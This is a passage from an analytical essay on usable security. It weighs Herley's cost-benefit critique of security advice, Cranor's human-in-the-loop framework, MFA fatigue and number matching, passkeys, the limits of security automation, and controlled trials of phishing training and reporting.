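An average can hide a small chance of ruin, but Herley thinks advice-givers make the opposite mistake by describing the worst case to users who care about the average. For phishing, the harm to a victim is 1/p, or 270, times the average harm per user. The inequality accounts for disasters, because they increase H, but under it a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million is no worse than losing a dollar for certain. Many people would rather lose the dollar, which is one reason they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. This preference could justify spending a few times the expected loss on a precaution, but hardly a hundred times.

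The estimate of the average loss could also be too low if it misses the largest losses. On Herley's figures, about 666,000 Americans fell for phishing each year and lost an average of $90, plus their time. For a minute a day spent following security advice to be worthwhile, the average harm per victim would have to be nearly $24,000. If a few very large losses accounted for all of that harm, one victim in a hundred would have to lose about $2.4 million. That is implausible for people banking at home, but a clerk who pays suppliers could lose that much of her employer's money.

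Whether a precaution is worthwhile can also depend on who bears the loss. Herley found that banks usually reimbursed victims of online fraud, and US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if she reported the loss within two days, even if she had been negligent. She might therefore gain almost nothing by being careful. His phishing calculation still holds, because the $60 million covers all losses, including the banks'. However, the calculation is for home users, and the result can be different at work.

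Suppose a company asks its 300 employees to spend a minute a day on a precaution. Over 220 working days this takes 1,100 hours, which costs $33,000 at $30 an hour. If the precaution reduces the annual chance of a $2 million breach from 5% to 2.5%, it saves an average of $50,000 a year. The company benefits overall, but each employee notices only the lost minutes.

Inglesant and Sasse object to Herley that losing student records could have "incalculable costs" for an organisation, so weak passwords are not a rational choice there. They also reject the idea that strict rules benefit the employer and burden only the staff, because the employer loses work and goodwill when staff lose time.

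One remedy is to change employees' incentives. In *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, Liu, Wang and Camp proposed a "risk budget" that rewards employees for keeping to the level of risk their organisation accepts. Kirlappos and colleagues observed that many employers instead reward productivity and rarely carry out their threats to punish people who break security rules, so an employee who ignores a rule to meet a deadline may be responding correctly to her incentives.

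Herley goes further, claiming that users understand the risks better than experts do, but the evidence for this is weaker. People can ignore useless advice for a bad reason that could also lead them to ignore good advice. Employees at the energy company thought that deleting files from a memory stick made them unrecoverable, and that a Windows password protected the data on a lost laptop.

People can misjudge the effort too. Sasse, Steves and colleagues (2014), in *The Great Authentication Fatigue*, asked 23 US government employees to record every time they had to prove their identity during one day. They averaged 23 times, and several were surprised that it was not more. Some of the ways they avoided authenticating caused problems for others. For example, employees who refused an official laptop because of the extra logins were out of contact on business trips, so colleagues waited days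 for their replies.

Herley answers that the experts have not made their case. He told Dark Reading, in *End users buck security advice for economic reasons*, that there are data on driving after six beers, and that anyone who believes in eight-character passwords should try harder to collect data on them. The demand is reasonable, but a lack of data does not show that the advice is bad. Nobody knew Δp for many password rules, so neither side could say whether the rules passed the test.

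### When a clearer message is still not worth reading

Much of this supports user-centred design. If users' effort is scarce, designers should remove demands that achieve little, as NIST later did with composition rules and regular password changes. Herley likewise recommends withdrawing outdated advice, ranking the rest by importance and aiming it at the people most at risk. In *More is Not the Answer*, he adds that there are "no pools of unexploited user effort".

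But Herley's argument also limits what a better interface can achieve. Suppose a browser displayed addresses so clearly that a user could check one in a second. According to an earlier study that Sasse, Steves and colleagues cite, people entered about eight passwords a day. Checking the address each time would take eight seconds a day, while on Herley's figures the average user lost about 0.6 seconds a day to phishing. That would be much better than spending a minute a day, but users would still be better off not checking.

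*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to privacy notices. A clearer notice is more worth reading, but it is still long, the harm is uncertain and the reader's decision is unlikely to change the outcome. But people are more attentive when they think it matters. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found this among users of AI tools, who adjusted their checking to the stakes and the time available.

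A precaution can therefore be worth real effort if people need it only rarely, when a lot is at stake. Suppose the clerk receives an invoice for $20,000 with new bank details. Telephoning the supplier takes her 20 minutes, which costs $10 at $30 an hour. If the call would reliably expose a fraud, it is worth making whenever the chance of fraud is greater than 1 in 2,000.

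## The case for taking the decision away from users

A precaution that takes none of the user's time passes Herley's test if it prevents any harm, however rare the attack. This is one reason to spare users the decision. Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, gives the example of antivirus programs, which at first asked the user what to do about every virus they found. Later programs repaired or isolated infected files by default, so protection no longer depended on a guess by a user who knew little about viruses.

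*Security Usability Fundamentals*, a guide for software developers, quotes the researcher Amir Herzberg's slogan for this approach, "Defend, don't ask", and describes rules for deciding when not to ask. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, have a policy of "no useless buttons": if a setting is secure and works for 95% of users, they adopt it and offer no choice. Microsoft's guidelines for Windows Vista told developers to leave out an error message if users were unlikely to change their behaviour because of it, which would rule out even an accurate warning if everybody clicks it away.

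### How a person in the loop can fail

A "human in the loop" is a person on whom a system relies. Cranor's framework is a checklist of reasons why such a person might fail at something that security depends on. It follows a message from the system to the person's response. Suppose the clerk has clicked a link to a page that imitates her bank's, and her browser has detected the imitation.

The browser has to warn the user of the danger, either passively, for example by changing the colour of an icon, or actively, by interrupting her work and perhaps blocking the page until she responds. An icon is easy to miss, but frequent interruptions about minor dangers can lead people to ignore warnings about serious ones too. An attacker may also hide or imitate the warning.

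The clerk then has to notice the warning and focus on it long enough to take it in. In one study Cranor cites, researchers told participants to look for warning symbols in a browser toolbar, and 25% still said they had not noticed any.

She also has to understand what the warning means and what to do. Some participants in another study mistook a phishing warning for a temporary fault with the website and kept clicking the link in the email to get round it. They never reached the fake page, so the mistake did them no harm.

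Someone who understands a warning may still not obey it. She also has to believe it and consider the danger more important than the delay to her work. One participant noticed that the browser offered a way to continue to the site, and concluded, "I figured it couldn't be that bad".

The last stage is behaviour, where the clerk has to be able to do what the message requires. Closing a page is easy, but most people can't remember a long list of random passwords. Cranor considered this the most critical failure of password policies, since users generally understood the rules. People also press the wrong button, forget a step, or can't tell whether what they did has worked. With training and written policies, the clerk also has to remember the instructions for weeks and recognise when they apply.

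A simple calculation shows why so many stages are a problem. Suppose people get through each of five stages nine times out of ten, and that failures at different stages are independent. Only 0.9⁵, or 59%, will take the safe course. If a designer makes one stage perfect, perhaps by rewriting the warning so that everybody understands it, the figure rises only to 66%. (Cranor did not mean the framework as a precise model, and people may skip or repeat stages.)

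She therefore put the remedies in order. The designer first lists every task in which security depends on a person and tries to automate each one, wholly or in part. For the tasks that remain, the designer then uses the checklist to work out how people might fail, and tries to support them with better warnings, reminders or training. If people still fail too often, the designer goes back to automation, because an automated method that looked too unreliable at first may be acceptable once tests show that people are even less reliable.

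This order suggests that the browser should block the false bank page and offer no way past. Cranor thought this was arguably better than a warning if the danger was significant and the browser rarely blocked legitimate sites by mistake. But browser makers believed they had to let users override the block.

She also gave reasons for keeping people involved. A person may know things that a computer does not, such as whether a colleague would really send this attachment. Some policies have too many special cases to program. A system that admits only certain people usually needs them to take part in proving who they are.

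### From "approve" to passkeys

Sign-in needs the user's involvement, so it is a good test of how much a designer can do for them. Many employers require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which combines different kinds of evidence, such as knowing a password and having a particular phone. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, describes a common version. The user enters their username and password, the service sends a notification to their phone, and they press "approve".

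*DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analysed nine months of login records from 2,559 people, nearly all of them students, at the University of California, Irvine, which used Duo, a popular MFA product. Excluding the slowest 5% of cases, people took an average of 7.8 seconds to respond to the Duo notification. Unfinished Duo requests caused 4.35% of logins to fail, and 25 of the 57 people who answered a survey had experienced at least one such failure. Respondents generally found Duo easy to use but annoying.

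An attacker who has stolen the clerk's password can make her phone display the same notification. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022), a post for Microsoft, reported that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. An attacker with the passwords of 300 employees could therefore expect to get into about three accounts by sending each employee one request.

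Attackers can send a user hundreds of approval requests in a short time, according to CISA, and NIST's new rules are meant to defeat this tactic. Some users approve a request by accident or because they assume it is genuine. If each request had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed is 63%. In practice the requests are not independent, because some users become suspicious after the first few, while others give in because they want to sleep. The method is older than push notifications. *Security Usability Fundamentals* describes Cabir, a mobile phone virus that kept reconnecting to nearby devices until their owners pressed "OK" to get rid of the message.

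There is a good reason to involve the clerk, because she knows whether she has just tried to log in, which is information the service lacks. The weakness is that the "approve" button works just as well if she presses it without thinking.

Number matching removes this weakness. The login screen shows a number, and the clerk has to type it into the app on her phone. If somebody else started the login, the number is on his screen, so she can't approve the request just to make it go away. He would have to contact her and persuade her to type it in. Weinert reported that in live tests, attacks by repeated requests stopped when Microsoft's customers turned on number matching together with a display of where the login came from and which app it was for. Weinert's post does not give the number of customers who took part, and the tests do not show how much each feature contributed.

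Microsoft's number had two digits, but NIST now asks for at least six. NIST also rejects designs in which users pick the right code from a short list, because they may guess it.

The service can sometimes act without her as well. A request reaches the phone only after somebody has entered the right password, so a request she denies is a sign that the password has been stolen. CISA recommends that security staff investigate such denials. Microsoft's system could make a user change her password after a suspicious login she had not approved.

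Number matching still fails against a convincing false website. Suppose the clerk enters her password on a page that imitates her employer's. The attacker's computer immediately passes it to the real service, which displays a number. The attacker copies this number onto the false page, the clerk types it into her phone as instructed, and the real service lets the attacker in. NIST explains that a code copied by hand is not tied to the connection it is meant to approve. CISA therefore recommends number matching only as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet adopt a phishing-resistant method.

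A passkey is such a method. It uses public-key cryptography, as PGP does, but the user never has to handle the keys:

1. When the clerk creates a passkey for a website, her device generates a pair of keys. The site keeps the public key, and the private key stays with her device or in the service that synchronises her passkeys.
2. When she wants to log in, the site sends a challenge, which is a random value that it has not used before.
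3. The browser establishes which site it is connected to, and the device looks for a key that belongs to that site's name.
4. If there is one, the clerk unlocks it with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN, and the device signs the challenge.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key and lets her in.

On a lookalike site, the process stops at the third step. The clerk may be certain that "paypa1" is PayPal, but her device has no key for that name, so there is nothing for her to hand over. The attacker can't get round this by passing on a challenge from the real site, because the browser goes by the name of the site it is actually connected to. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the claimant being the person who is logging in. All the lessons about reading addresses from right to left become unnecessary for this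 purpose. (An attacker who managed to obtain a certificate for the real site's name could still defeat the check, which is why NIST considers another method, tied to the encrypted connection itself, more secure.)

Yee had set sign-in aside because making it easier for the owner might also make it easier for a thief. Passkeys largely avoid this conflict, because the thief needs the device or the account that stores the keys, and the clerk cannot type either into a web page. They also seem faster. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025), based on nine large services including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, put the average sign-in at 8.5 seconds with a passkey and 31.2 seconds with traditional MFA.

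The FIDO Alliance's figures on passkeys call for some caution because it is an industry association that promotes them and its members supplied the data. In the Alliance's 2025 index, 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds* reports that the 2026 success rate was again 93% for passkeys, but 78% for passwords and traditional MFA. The advantage fell from 30 percentage points to 15, probably in part because the Alliance surveyed different services and compared passkeys with a different set of alternatives. All eight services that measured phishing in 2026 reported fewer successful attacks after introducing passkeys. This is consistent with how passkeys work, but doesn't show how large the reduction was or what else the services had changed.

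### Why so many people still type passwords

Passkeys are now common, though far from universal. The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) estimated that 5 billion were in active use. In the 2026 index, passkeys made up an average of 36% of successful sign-ins at the services that reported this figure, up from 26% a year earlier. Use varies widely between sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* reports that users of Dashlane, a password manager, logged in with a passkey 28% of the time at Google, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay.

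Workplaces have been slow to give up passwords. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance surveyed 1,400 people who help decide how employees sign in at organisations with at least 500 staff. In 57% of the organisations, the most common method was still one that an attacker can phish: a password with an authenticator app (28%), a password with a code sent by text or email (18%), or a password alone (11%). Only 30% mainly used passkeys.

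Help Net Security's *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (2026) describes a survey of 1,890 technology and security professionals by Yubico, which makes security keys, and Okta, which sells sign-in software. Although 87% said they were familiar with passkeys, the most common way of signing in at work, at 43%, was a username and password. Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to using passkeys. About half of the respondents had received a password when they started the job, and Yubico and Okta argue that people keep using whatever the IT department gives them on the first day. If so, an employer can change more by replacing the password it hands out than by explaining the advantages of passkeys.

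Adding a passkey to an account does not remove the password. If the service accepts both, a lookalike site can show a message that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password, and the clerk must again judge for herself whether the page is genuine. The device protects her fully from this trick only once the service stops accepting the password. Few services have done this, although LY Corporation has set a deadline of spring 2027 for users of Yahoo Japan to adopt passkeys.

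### Encryption without key management

Since the PGP study, designers have moved much of key management into software. Payne and Edwards describe an early stage of this change. By 2008, nearly every major email program included S/MIME, a standard for encrypted mail, but few people used it. One likely reason was the burden of obtaining a certificate, which each user had to do first.

In 2005, Simson Garfinkel and Robert Miller tested email software that created a key pair automatically whenever somebody set up a new email identity. The method, called key continuity management, relies on software recognising the key that a correspondent has used before. It was effective against attackers who impersonated a known correspondent, but less so against attackers who wrote under a new identity. If a clerk's manager has always used one key, the software can flag a message in his name that uses another,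 but it has no earlier key to compare when a stranger claims to be the new auditor.

Messaging apps used the same approach for far more people. In 2016, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its more than one billion users, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages. The app creates the keys, gets the other person's public key from the company's server and encrypts every message, so users do not have to choose encryption or know that keys exist.

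However, the app relies on the server for the right key. A dishonest or hacked server could supply an attacker's key instead, and the attacker could then read each message and pass it on. To check for this, two WhatsApp users can compare a 60-digit number or scan a code from each other's phones. The check is optional, and few people have much reason to do it, since their messages arrive either way. A changed key is also weak evidence of an attack, because a contact's key changes when they reinstall the app on a new phone. So the software took over the task that most of the PGP participants had failed at, and left users with a check against a much rarer attack.

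Automatic encryption also spares people from having to choose between protecting a message and avoiding looking paranoid. *Security Automation Considered Harmful?* (Edwards, Poole and Stoll, 2007) mentions a study of an organisation whose members sometimes left messages unencrypted because they feared seeming paranoid to their colleagues. If the software encrypts everything without showing it, nobody can draw conclusions about the sender from the encryption.

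### Where automation goes wrong

Edwards and colleagues accept that automation "done right" might have helped in that organisation, but most of their paper is about its limits. They define security automation as any technology that effectively removes the security decision from the user, and they order their examples from most to least rigid. The first are rules built into a program, such as software that accepts a connection only with the right key. Next are rules that somebody sets in advance, such as an administrator's firewall rules and the file permissions that a user sets once and forgets. The last are systems that keep adapting, such as a spam filter that learns from each user's mail.

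Rigid rules work well if the answer is the same for everybody. Nobody wants known malicious code to run, and a person couldn't inspect network traffic fast enough to find it. But there may be no general answer to whether the clerk should trust a particular online shop, or whether a colleague may see her draft this week. People reveal information gradually, make exceptions and change their minds. Some systems try to account for this by giving each person a role with fixed rights. In one collaborative writing tool that Edwards and colleagues cite, the roles changed so often that keeping them up to date soon took more effort than the access controls were worth.

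An automatic decision also reflects the values of whoever set it up. An administrator who has to clean up after a break-in may prefer strict rules that hinder everyone else's work. Edwards and colleagues also give a more troubling example, in which Canada's second-largest telecoms company used its control of the network to block subscribers from the website of the telecommunications workers' union. The filtering did what the company intended, so better technology would not have helped the subscribers.

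A default can serve the wrong person even when nobody thinks of it as a policy. The file-sharing program Kazaa, which Payne and Edwards discuss, shared a user's download folder and everything in it without asking, so anyone who saved downloads directly to the main drive, C:, opened the entire drive to strangers. When Nathan Good and Aaron Krekelberg tested the program, only 2 of 12 users could work out which files they were sharing. The default helped a network that depended on people sharing files, at the risk of exposing the tax records of anyone who kept them on the same drive.

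Accuracy is a separate problem, and it is worst when attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, ten of which are attacks, and its filter catches nine of them but also blocks 1% of harmless messages. Of the roughly 109 emails it blocks, about 100 are harmless. This may be acceptable if employees can find the blocked messages in a separate folder. But Edwards and colleagues warn that many users will switch the filter off the first time it permanently deletes something important.

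When the software can't decide, it can either ask the user or carry on as if nothing were wrong. Carrying on may do damage that nobody notices. Asking gives a difficult case to someone who has had no practice, because the software has handled all the easy ones. Edwards and colleagues quote Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that designers who automate what they can leave people with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and often little support for doing them.

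They conclude that designers should check how accurate the automation is, whose values it follows, whether it makes the decision simpler, and how people will find out about mistakes and recover from them. They also suggest looking for a way to change the task so that the question does not arise. In one of Payne and Edwards's examples, users joined a secure wireless network called Network-in-a-Box by pointing their laptops at the access point, which exchanged the necessary information with the laptop by infrared. This took 51 seconds on average, compared with nearly ten minutes for a commercial product. Users still decided which network to join, but they never had to answer a question about certificates.

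Edwards and colleagues argue from earlier studies and did not test their guidelines. Their objections are also weaker against passkeys than against filters or access rules, because whether a key belongs to a certain website is a fact that doesn't depend on users' values. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Cranor recommended the guidelines to designers who are considering automation. However, she would start by trying to automate a task, while Edwards and colleagues would first ask whether it should be automated.

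### When the clerk loses her phone

Passkeys still have the problem of exceptions. If the clerk loses her phone and her passkeys were only on that phone, she no longer has a device that can recognise the right website, and another person or system has to establish who she is.

In a FIDO Alliance workplace survey, 89% of organisations were confident they could restore an employee's access after the loss of a passkey, though only 38% were very confident. 51% attributed their confidence to a secure process run by administrators, and 40% to verification by a manager or colleague. Both involve a person's judgement, so an attacker who can't phish the clerk may instead ring the helpdesk, claim to be her assistant or husband, and say she has lost her phone and has to pay a supplier by noon. The employee who answers is then in the same position as the clerk was when a caller told her an invented story.

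The organisations' confidence does not show that their procedures would withstand such a call. Still, human judgement suits recovery requests better than ordinary logins, because employees log in many times a day but rarely lose their phones. An employer can therefore have a trained person spend half an hour on a recovery request and ring the employee's manager on a known number.

It can also make recovery requests rarer. In the same survey, 41% of the confident organisations had employees register more than one passkey or device, so that a clerk who lost one could log in with another. Others (42%) relied on recovery through a cloud service. Cloud recovery is convenient, but it makes the cloud account a target, and the clerk may have to recover that account too. Printed recovery codes are another option, but a fake website can capture them as easily as a password, and NIST does not count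 them as resistant to phishing.

### Can the system know without asking?

Cranor advises designers to consider, before asking users anything, whether users will know something that would let them make a better decision than the software could. Together with the objections from Edwards and colleagues, this suggests testing any security prompt by whether the system could determine the right answer without asking.

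A system can make a decision for the user if the right choice doesn't depend on what she in particular wants, or if her actions have already shown what she wants. It also needs the relevant facts. It doesn't have to be infallible, because she makes mistakes too, and asking her takes up her time. But its mistakes should do less harm in total than hers would, which is easier to achieve if somebody can notice and reverse them.

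A device can check a website's identity at login without asking the user, because it has a record of which key belongs to which site. It can't answer an "approve" notification for her, since only she knows whether she started the login. The designer then has a good reason to involve her, but should make a thoughtless answer difficult, as number matching does by requiring her to enter a number shown on the login screen.

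Many decisions depend only partly on information the system has. Accounting software can detect that an invoice has different bank details from the last one, but only the supplier can confirm that they are genuine. The software could therefore hold the payment until the clerk has phoned the supplier, so that she has to phone only when the details have changed.

The agent's command to delete every file with "copy" in its name is similar. The software can list the files that would be deleted, and could move them to the recycle bin so the clerk can recover them. An automated reviewer might flag one as a possible contract. But the clerk asked the agent to delete duplicates, and whether "signed photocopy of contract.pdf" is a duplicate depends on whether the original is still in the filing cabinet, which the software can't check.

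## The case for training users, and what the trials found

Supporters of training start from the decisions that a designer cannot make for the user. Only the clerk can look in the filing cabinet, and she will do so only if it occurs to her that the agent may have made a mistake. Passkeys keep a fake website from getting her login, but they don't help when a caller claims to be the new auditor, or when an email asks her to pay a genuine invoice into a different account. Supporters argue that if attackers can always find a way to target a person, that person should be trained.

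Staff can also catch attacks that software misses. A filter can check which computer sent a message, but a clerk knows whether she has ordered anything from the sender. In *When technology is not enough* (2025), employees of an industrial company described checking whether an email was expected, opening internal systems through the intranet instead of a link, and asking the IT department when unsure. *EPhishCADE* (2025) describes employees' reports as an "essential complement" to automatic tools, because attackers keep changing their methods to get past them. According to *Phishing Codebook* (2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises employers to train staff to identify and report phishing, as one of several layers of protection.

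How an employer talks about its staff may also matter. Someone who has often heard that users are the weakest link has little reason to report that she has just typed her password into a fake page, even though the security team could limit the damage if it knew at once. Some employers therefore tell staff that they are part of the defence. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues quote the slogan "Be a Human Firewall" from their own institution, the University of California San Diego (UCSD).

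### The San Diego trial

Employers mainly use two forms of training against phishing. One is an annual course, usually a set of online videos and quizzes that everyone has to complete. The other is embedded training, in which the employer sends staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page explaining that the email was a test and how to recognise the next one. The idea is that people learn best immediately after a mistake.

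Early studies of embedded training were encouraging, but many took place in laboratories, where volunteers had time for the lesson and, in one study, spent 15 minutes on it. Some studies in real workplaces found that employees clicked on phishing links less over time, but these studies had no untrained group for comparison.

Ho and colleagues ran a trial with a control group among 19,789 employees of UCSD Health, a large medical centre. Employees received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023. UCSD Health randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole trial. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static text or an interactive exercise, and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had clicked.

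On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, but small compared with the variation among the trial's ten emails. A fake notice about resetting an Outlook account caught 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy caught 30.8%. If an email would catch 30 of 300 untrained employees, a reduction of 1.7 points would prevent about five of those clicks. The attacker would still get about 25, when one might be enough.

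Embedded training also teaches only the people who click, a median of 10% of staff in each round. Many of the others clicked on later emails. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once.

Ho and colleagues found no relationship between how recently people had taken the annual course and whether they clicked on phishing links. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group, and the comparison cannot rule out a benefit that lasts more than a year without fading. But earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes disappeared within months, so if the course helped, people who had taken it recently should have clicked less.

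### Few people read the lesson

One likely reason for the small effect is that employees paid little attention to the training pages. They closed 37% to 51% of the pages immediately, depending on the group, and completed only 24% of the lessons. They were just as likely to complete a repeat lesson as their first, so boredom with the programme does not explain their inattention. A clerk who clicked because she was in a hurry is still in a hurry when the lesson appears, and she will only put so much effort into security anyway.

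People who finished an interactive exercise were about 19% less likely to fall for a later phishing email than people who received the exercise but did not finish it. However, finishing was voluntary, and people conscientious enough to answer every question may also be more careful with their email. If so, they would have done better even without the exercise.

Ho and colleagues reply that such a difference between people should also have shown up among those who finished a static page, and it did not. Their odds of falling for a later email rose by 18.5% with each static lesson they completed. This is some evidence that the exercise itself helped. But finishing a static page required only a press of a button, while finishing the exercise required an answer to every question, so the people who finished the exercise may have been more careful. Even if the 19% reduction applied to everybody,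 an email that would have fooled 30% of staff would still fool about a quarter.

### A fall of 52% without a control group

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, October 2025) seems to show that training can work much better than this. It followed just over 1,300 employees of 20 European companies under one owner through 2024, and reported a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months. In January, 8.5% of the simulated attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. Employees who fell for a test had to complete a short course before they resumed normal work, whereas those in San Diego could close the page.

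But the study had no control group, because everyone received the training. The owner divided employees at random into 30 groups only to spread out the emails and make it harder for colleagues to warn one another. The 52% therefore comes from comparing January with later months, and the emails changed in between. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. At the click rates found in San Diego, an employer that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June would see clicks fall by 94% even if it had trained nobody. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

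Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who fell for one test did not fall for another. We would expect a figure like this even if nobody had learned anything. If everyone had a 5.1% chance, the average in the study, of falling for each of ten emails, about 41% would fall for at least one, and 78% of those would fall for only one.

Compulsory lessons may still work better than optional ones, and some of the fall may be real. The best check is *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), which studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. The company randomly assigned them to a compulsory lecture course, the same course with interactive exercises, or no training until the study was over. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email. Training had no significant effect on how many people clicked or reported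 the email. The difficulty of the email mattered more: 7.0% clicked when it was easy to recognise as phishing, and 15.0% when it was hard.

For legal reasons, the company had to train nearly everyone, so the control group had only 462 people. With a click rate of around 10%, chance could move that group's result up or down by 2.7 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed an effect as small as the one in San Diego, but it would very probably have detected a halving of clicks. The study does not settle the question, because its employees took their course in advance, while those in the European study took theirs after a mistake.

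### The lesson or the reminder

Optional lessons can do harm. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight simulated emails each to more than 14,000 employees of a large company over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half did so 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times for the other half. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. A simple warning above the email reduced dangerous actions by two-thirds, although the company put these warnings only on the simulated emails.

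Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the reminder. They sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees. Some of those who fell for one saw a training page. Others instead received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group received neither. Among people who fell for at least one email and had a chance to improve, ten of 127 in the control group fell for all three, compared with one of 151 who saw the page and two of 136 who received the warning.

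These are small numbers, but the warning worked about as well as the lesson, which suggests that most of the benefit came from being reminded, although the warning also contained a threat. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly said that little of the material was new to them. If their problem was attention and not knowledge, a longer lesson would not have helped, and the effect of a reminder wears off. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice brought no significant improvement.

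In *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt even the value of the reminder. They analysed 17 simulated campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who clicked on one email, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but after allowing for these, they estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest that a friendly training page may teach people that clicking has no bad consequences. The increase almost vanished when the page dealt with emotions or mental shortcuts and also explained how to report an email.

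This is compatible with the San Diego result because the studies made different comparisons. The San Diego trial compared people who clicked and saw a lesson with people who clicked and saw an error message, while Hydari and colleagues compared people who clicked and saw a lesson with people who did not click. If a harmless click makes people bolder, a lesson could reduce that effect without eliminating it. The data from Hydari and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the click from that of the lesson, because everyone who clicked saw a lesson and the university did not assign the different pages at random.

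### One report can protect everyone

Although an attacker who emails 300 employees needs only one of them to make a mistake, emailing so many people also makes it more likely that someone will report the message quickly. In their 15-month study, Lain and colleagues found that employees reported about 9% of the simulated emails, and that about a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes. So roughly one recipient in a hundred reports an email within five minutes. If 300 people receive it, the chance that at least one does so is about 95%. The security team can then block the link before most of the others have opened the message.

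The company had given about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they showed no sign of tiring of using it over the 15 months. In the last five months, their reports were enough to reveal 252 real phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails. Software sorted the reports first, so the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 a day by hand.

Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, but this seems to include the simulated emails. Of the 7,191 other reports, about half concerned harmless emails, a third concerned spam and 18% concerned malicious emails. A high rate of false reports is tolerable if software can deal with them, because a missed campaign can be expensive.

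False reports make extra work for employees, as Doing, Barbaro and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank*. They studied 50,000 emails that staff at a bank with about 60,000 employees had reported. Of these, 34.8% were harmless and 26.1% malicious, and most of the rest were simulated phishing. The bank moved each reported email to the employee's deleted items, so after a false alarm the employee had to find it again before acting on it. After a large wave of simulated phishing, reports of harmless emails rose, but reports of malicious ones did not. The simulations did prompt some employees to report an email for the first time.

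One week in December, many of the bank's employees reported a genuine email that gave them 60 minutes to change an expired password. They had learned in training to be suspicious of time pressure, so the mistake was sensible. The fault lay with whoever wrote the email, because it looked like an attack.

There is little evidence that training makes people report more. In an early poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) wrote that interactive training had increased reporting by 37%, but their full study found no significant effect. Hydari and colleagues found that the reporting rate rose by 0.8 percentage points, from 5.6%, after people clicked and received a lesson. In the 2024 study by Lain and colleagues, promising people a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email made no clear difference. Feedback looks more promising. In the 15-month study, people who were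 told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. But some of the people in the comparison group had only ever reported harmless emails, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Reporting also has limits that encouraging it won't remove. Rozema and Davis grouped their results by email and by type of training, and in 36% to 55% of the combinations somebody reported the email before anybody clicked. In the rest, either somebody clicked before the first report or nobody reported the email. If an attacker writes to only one employee, no colleague can report the message first.

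### Procedures that work even when the fake is perfect

Training in recognition prepares a clerk to judge whether an email with a supplier's new bank details is genuine. If a procedure requires her to confirm any such change by ringing the supplier on a number already in the company's records, she can believe a fraudulent email and still not pay the thief. She still has to learn the procedure, but that takes only a few minutes, and the procedure does not go out of date when attackers write better emails.

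The trials provide little evidence about this kind of training, because they measured clicks, dangerous actions and reports. The company in the 15-month study tried a simulated "CEO fraud" email, in which an attacker poses as the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused confusion. The European study provides some indirect evidence. When new employees were joining, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of successful simulated attacks. This means they fell for the emails at least three times as often as everyone else, even though they had to pass an introductory course before they could use the company's systems. They had less practice with the tests, but they may also have been unsure what a normal payroll request looked like, or whom to ask.

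An employer with an hour of each employee's time should therefore spend little of it teaching people to spot fakes, since the best trial found a gain of less than two percentage points. It would do better to show them where the report button is, promise that nobody will get into trouble for a false alarm or an honest mistake, and explain which requests they must always check and how. Managers have to follow the procedure too. If the finance director sometimes demands an urgent payment by email and is annoyed when the clerk rings to check, the clerk will learn not to check his requests, and an attacker will only need to use his name.

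## Whether people attend to prompts they see often

Many people close security prompts immediately, as the San Diego employees did with their training pages. Supporters of user-centred design tend to blame the prompt, which may be hard to understand or appear for no good reason. Supporters of automation more often blame a human limit, because it is hard to keep attending to a question whose answer is nearly always yes. If the design is at fault, a better prompt should get people's attention and keep it, whereas a human limit should make attention decline with repetition however good the prompt is.

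### Microsoft's figures from Windows Vista

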